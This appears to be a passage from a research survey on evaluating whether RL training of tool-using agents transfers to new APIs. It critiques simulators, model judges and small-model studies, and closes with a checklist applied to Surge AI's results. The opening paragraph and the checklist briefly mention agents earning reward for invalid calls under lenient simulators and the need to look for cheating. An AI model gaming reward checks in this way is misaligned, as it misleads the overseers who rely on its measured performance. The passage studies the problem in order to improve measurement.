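An agent trained with a lenient simulator can earn reward for calls that a real API would reject. When the agent is tested on the real API, its score drops and transfer looks poor, although the simulator caused the drop. If training and testing use the same simulator, the drop doesn't appear, and transfer looks better than it will be after deployment.

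A separate model that checks the arguments helps only partly. *Gecko* (2026) reports that such checkers caught every syntactic error but only 63% to 71% of semantic errors, where a call has the right form but the wrong meaning. *Firefly* (2026) replays recorded responses from real APIs and returns an error when no recorded call matches. This prevents invented data, but it can penalize an agent for a valid call that nobody recorded. The best check is to replay a sample of calls from each cell on the real service, using a test account, and count how many bad calls were accepted and how many valid calls were rejected.

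Model judges need a similar comparison with people. In *MCP-Persona*, the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on 82 of 970 checkpoints, or 8.5%. Tasks average between five and six checkpoints, so if the disagreements were independent, nearly 40% of tasks would contain at least one. Wang and colleagues found that the judge sometimes marked an agent down for succeeding with a tool other than the expected one. That bias is especially harmful in a test of tool shift, where agents are meant to use different tools.

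### What small models can show about large ones

Most of the controlled studies in the earlier sections used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train those several times and compare them with the base model. The studies show, for example, that a high score on new tasks in the training environment can hide a loss elsewhere, and that an agent can master a tool without learning to notice when the tool's function has changed. These findings are good reasons to run the same tests on a frontier system, and none of the measurement errors above depends on a model's size.

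The size of an effect is much less likely to carry over to larger models. Kumar and colleagues developed an RL method that gives separate credit to each stage of a tool call. Its average advantage over the best standard RL method was 9.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. Because the advantage shrank by 30% between two small models, any estimate of its size in a frontier model would be a guess.

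Zhou and colleagues tested 21 models, nearly all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that some weaknesses persist as models grow. Misleading information about cost or speed cut accuracy by roughly 40%, runtime errors cut it by roughly 30%, and larger models were not reliably better. It is therefore unsafe to assume that size alone will solve the problem, but these results provide little evidence about systems far outside that size range.

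Developers also train frontier models differently from the models in these studies. In their tests with simulators, Xi et al. and Liu et al. mostly trained a model in one environment at a time. A commercial model may have trained in thousands, and outsiders seldom know which, so they can't be sure that a test environment is new to it. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a frontier agent can do very well in unfamiliar games. Without access to Astra's base model and training record, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate how much of that ability came from RL, or how much performance Astra would lose with an unfamiliar set of business tools.

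### A checklist for reading a transfer claim

Surge AI's study is a good example because the model is larger than most and the company sells training environments. After SFT and RL, success rose by 17.3 points on held-out tasks from the training collection, 9.6 on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-bench and 3.5 on BFCL. Surge AI concludes that the training generalised beyond its own environments.

| Question | Surge AI's claim |
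|---|---|
| What changed between training and testing? | The tasks and the tools changed together. The study doesn't describe the test harness. |
| How new are the test tools, to the RL run and to the base model? | Surge AI says the benchmarks are disjoint from the training set, but it named the training collection after Toolathlon, and both involve office work. |
| Does the comparison isolate RL? | The main figures compare SFT plus RL with the base model. |
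| How much of the in-domain gain carried over? | 55% on Toolathlon, 31% on τ²-bench and 20% on BFCL. |
| Could the gain be mostly call format? | Possibly in part. The study reports no format control. |
| Is any base score too low to show a loss? | Yes, in Toolathlon's Office category, which started at 0.0%. |
| Has anyone audited the success checks, simulators and judges, and looked for cheating? | Programs check the final state in the training tasks. The study reports no audit. |
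| Are the margins of error smaller than the gain, and do the figures agree with each other? | The study gives no margins. On Toolathlon's 108 tasks, 9.6 points is about ten tasks. |
| Do the model and tools resemble the ones you will use? | The evidence is most relevant to office agents of a similar size, and weaker for other kinds of work. |
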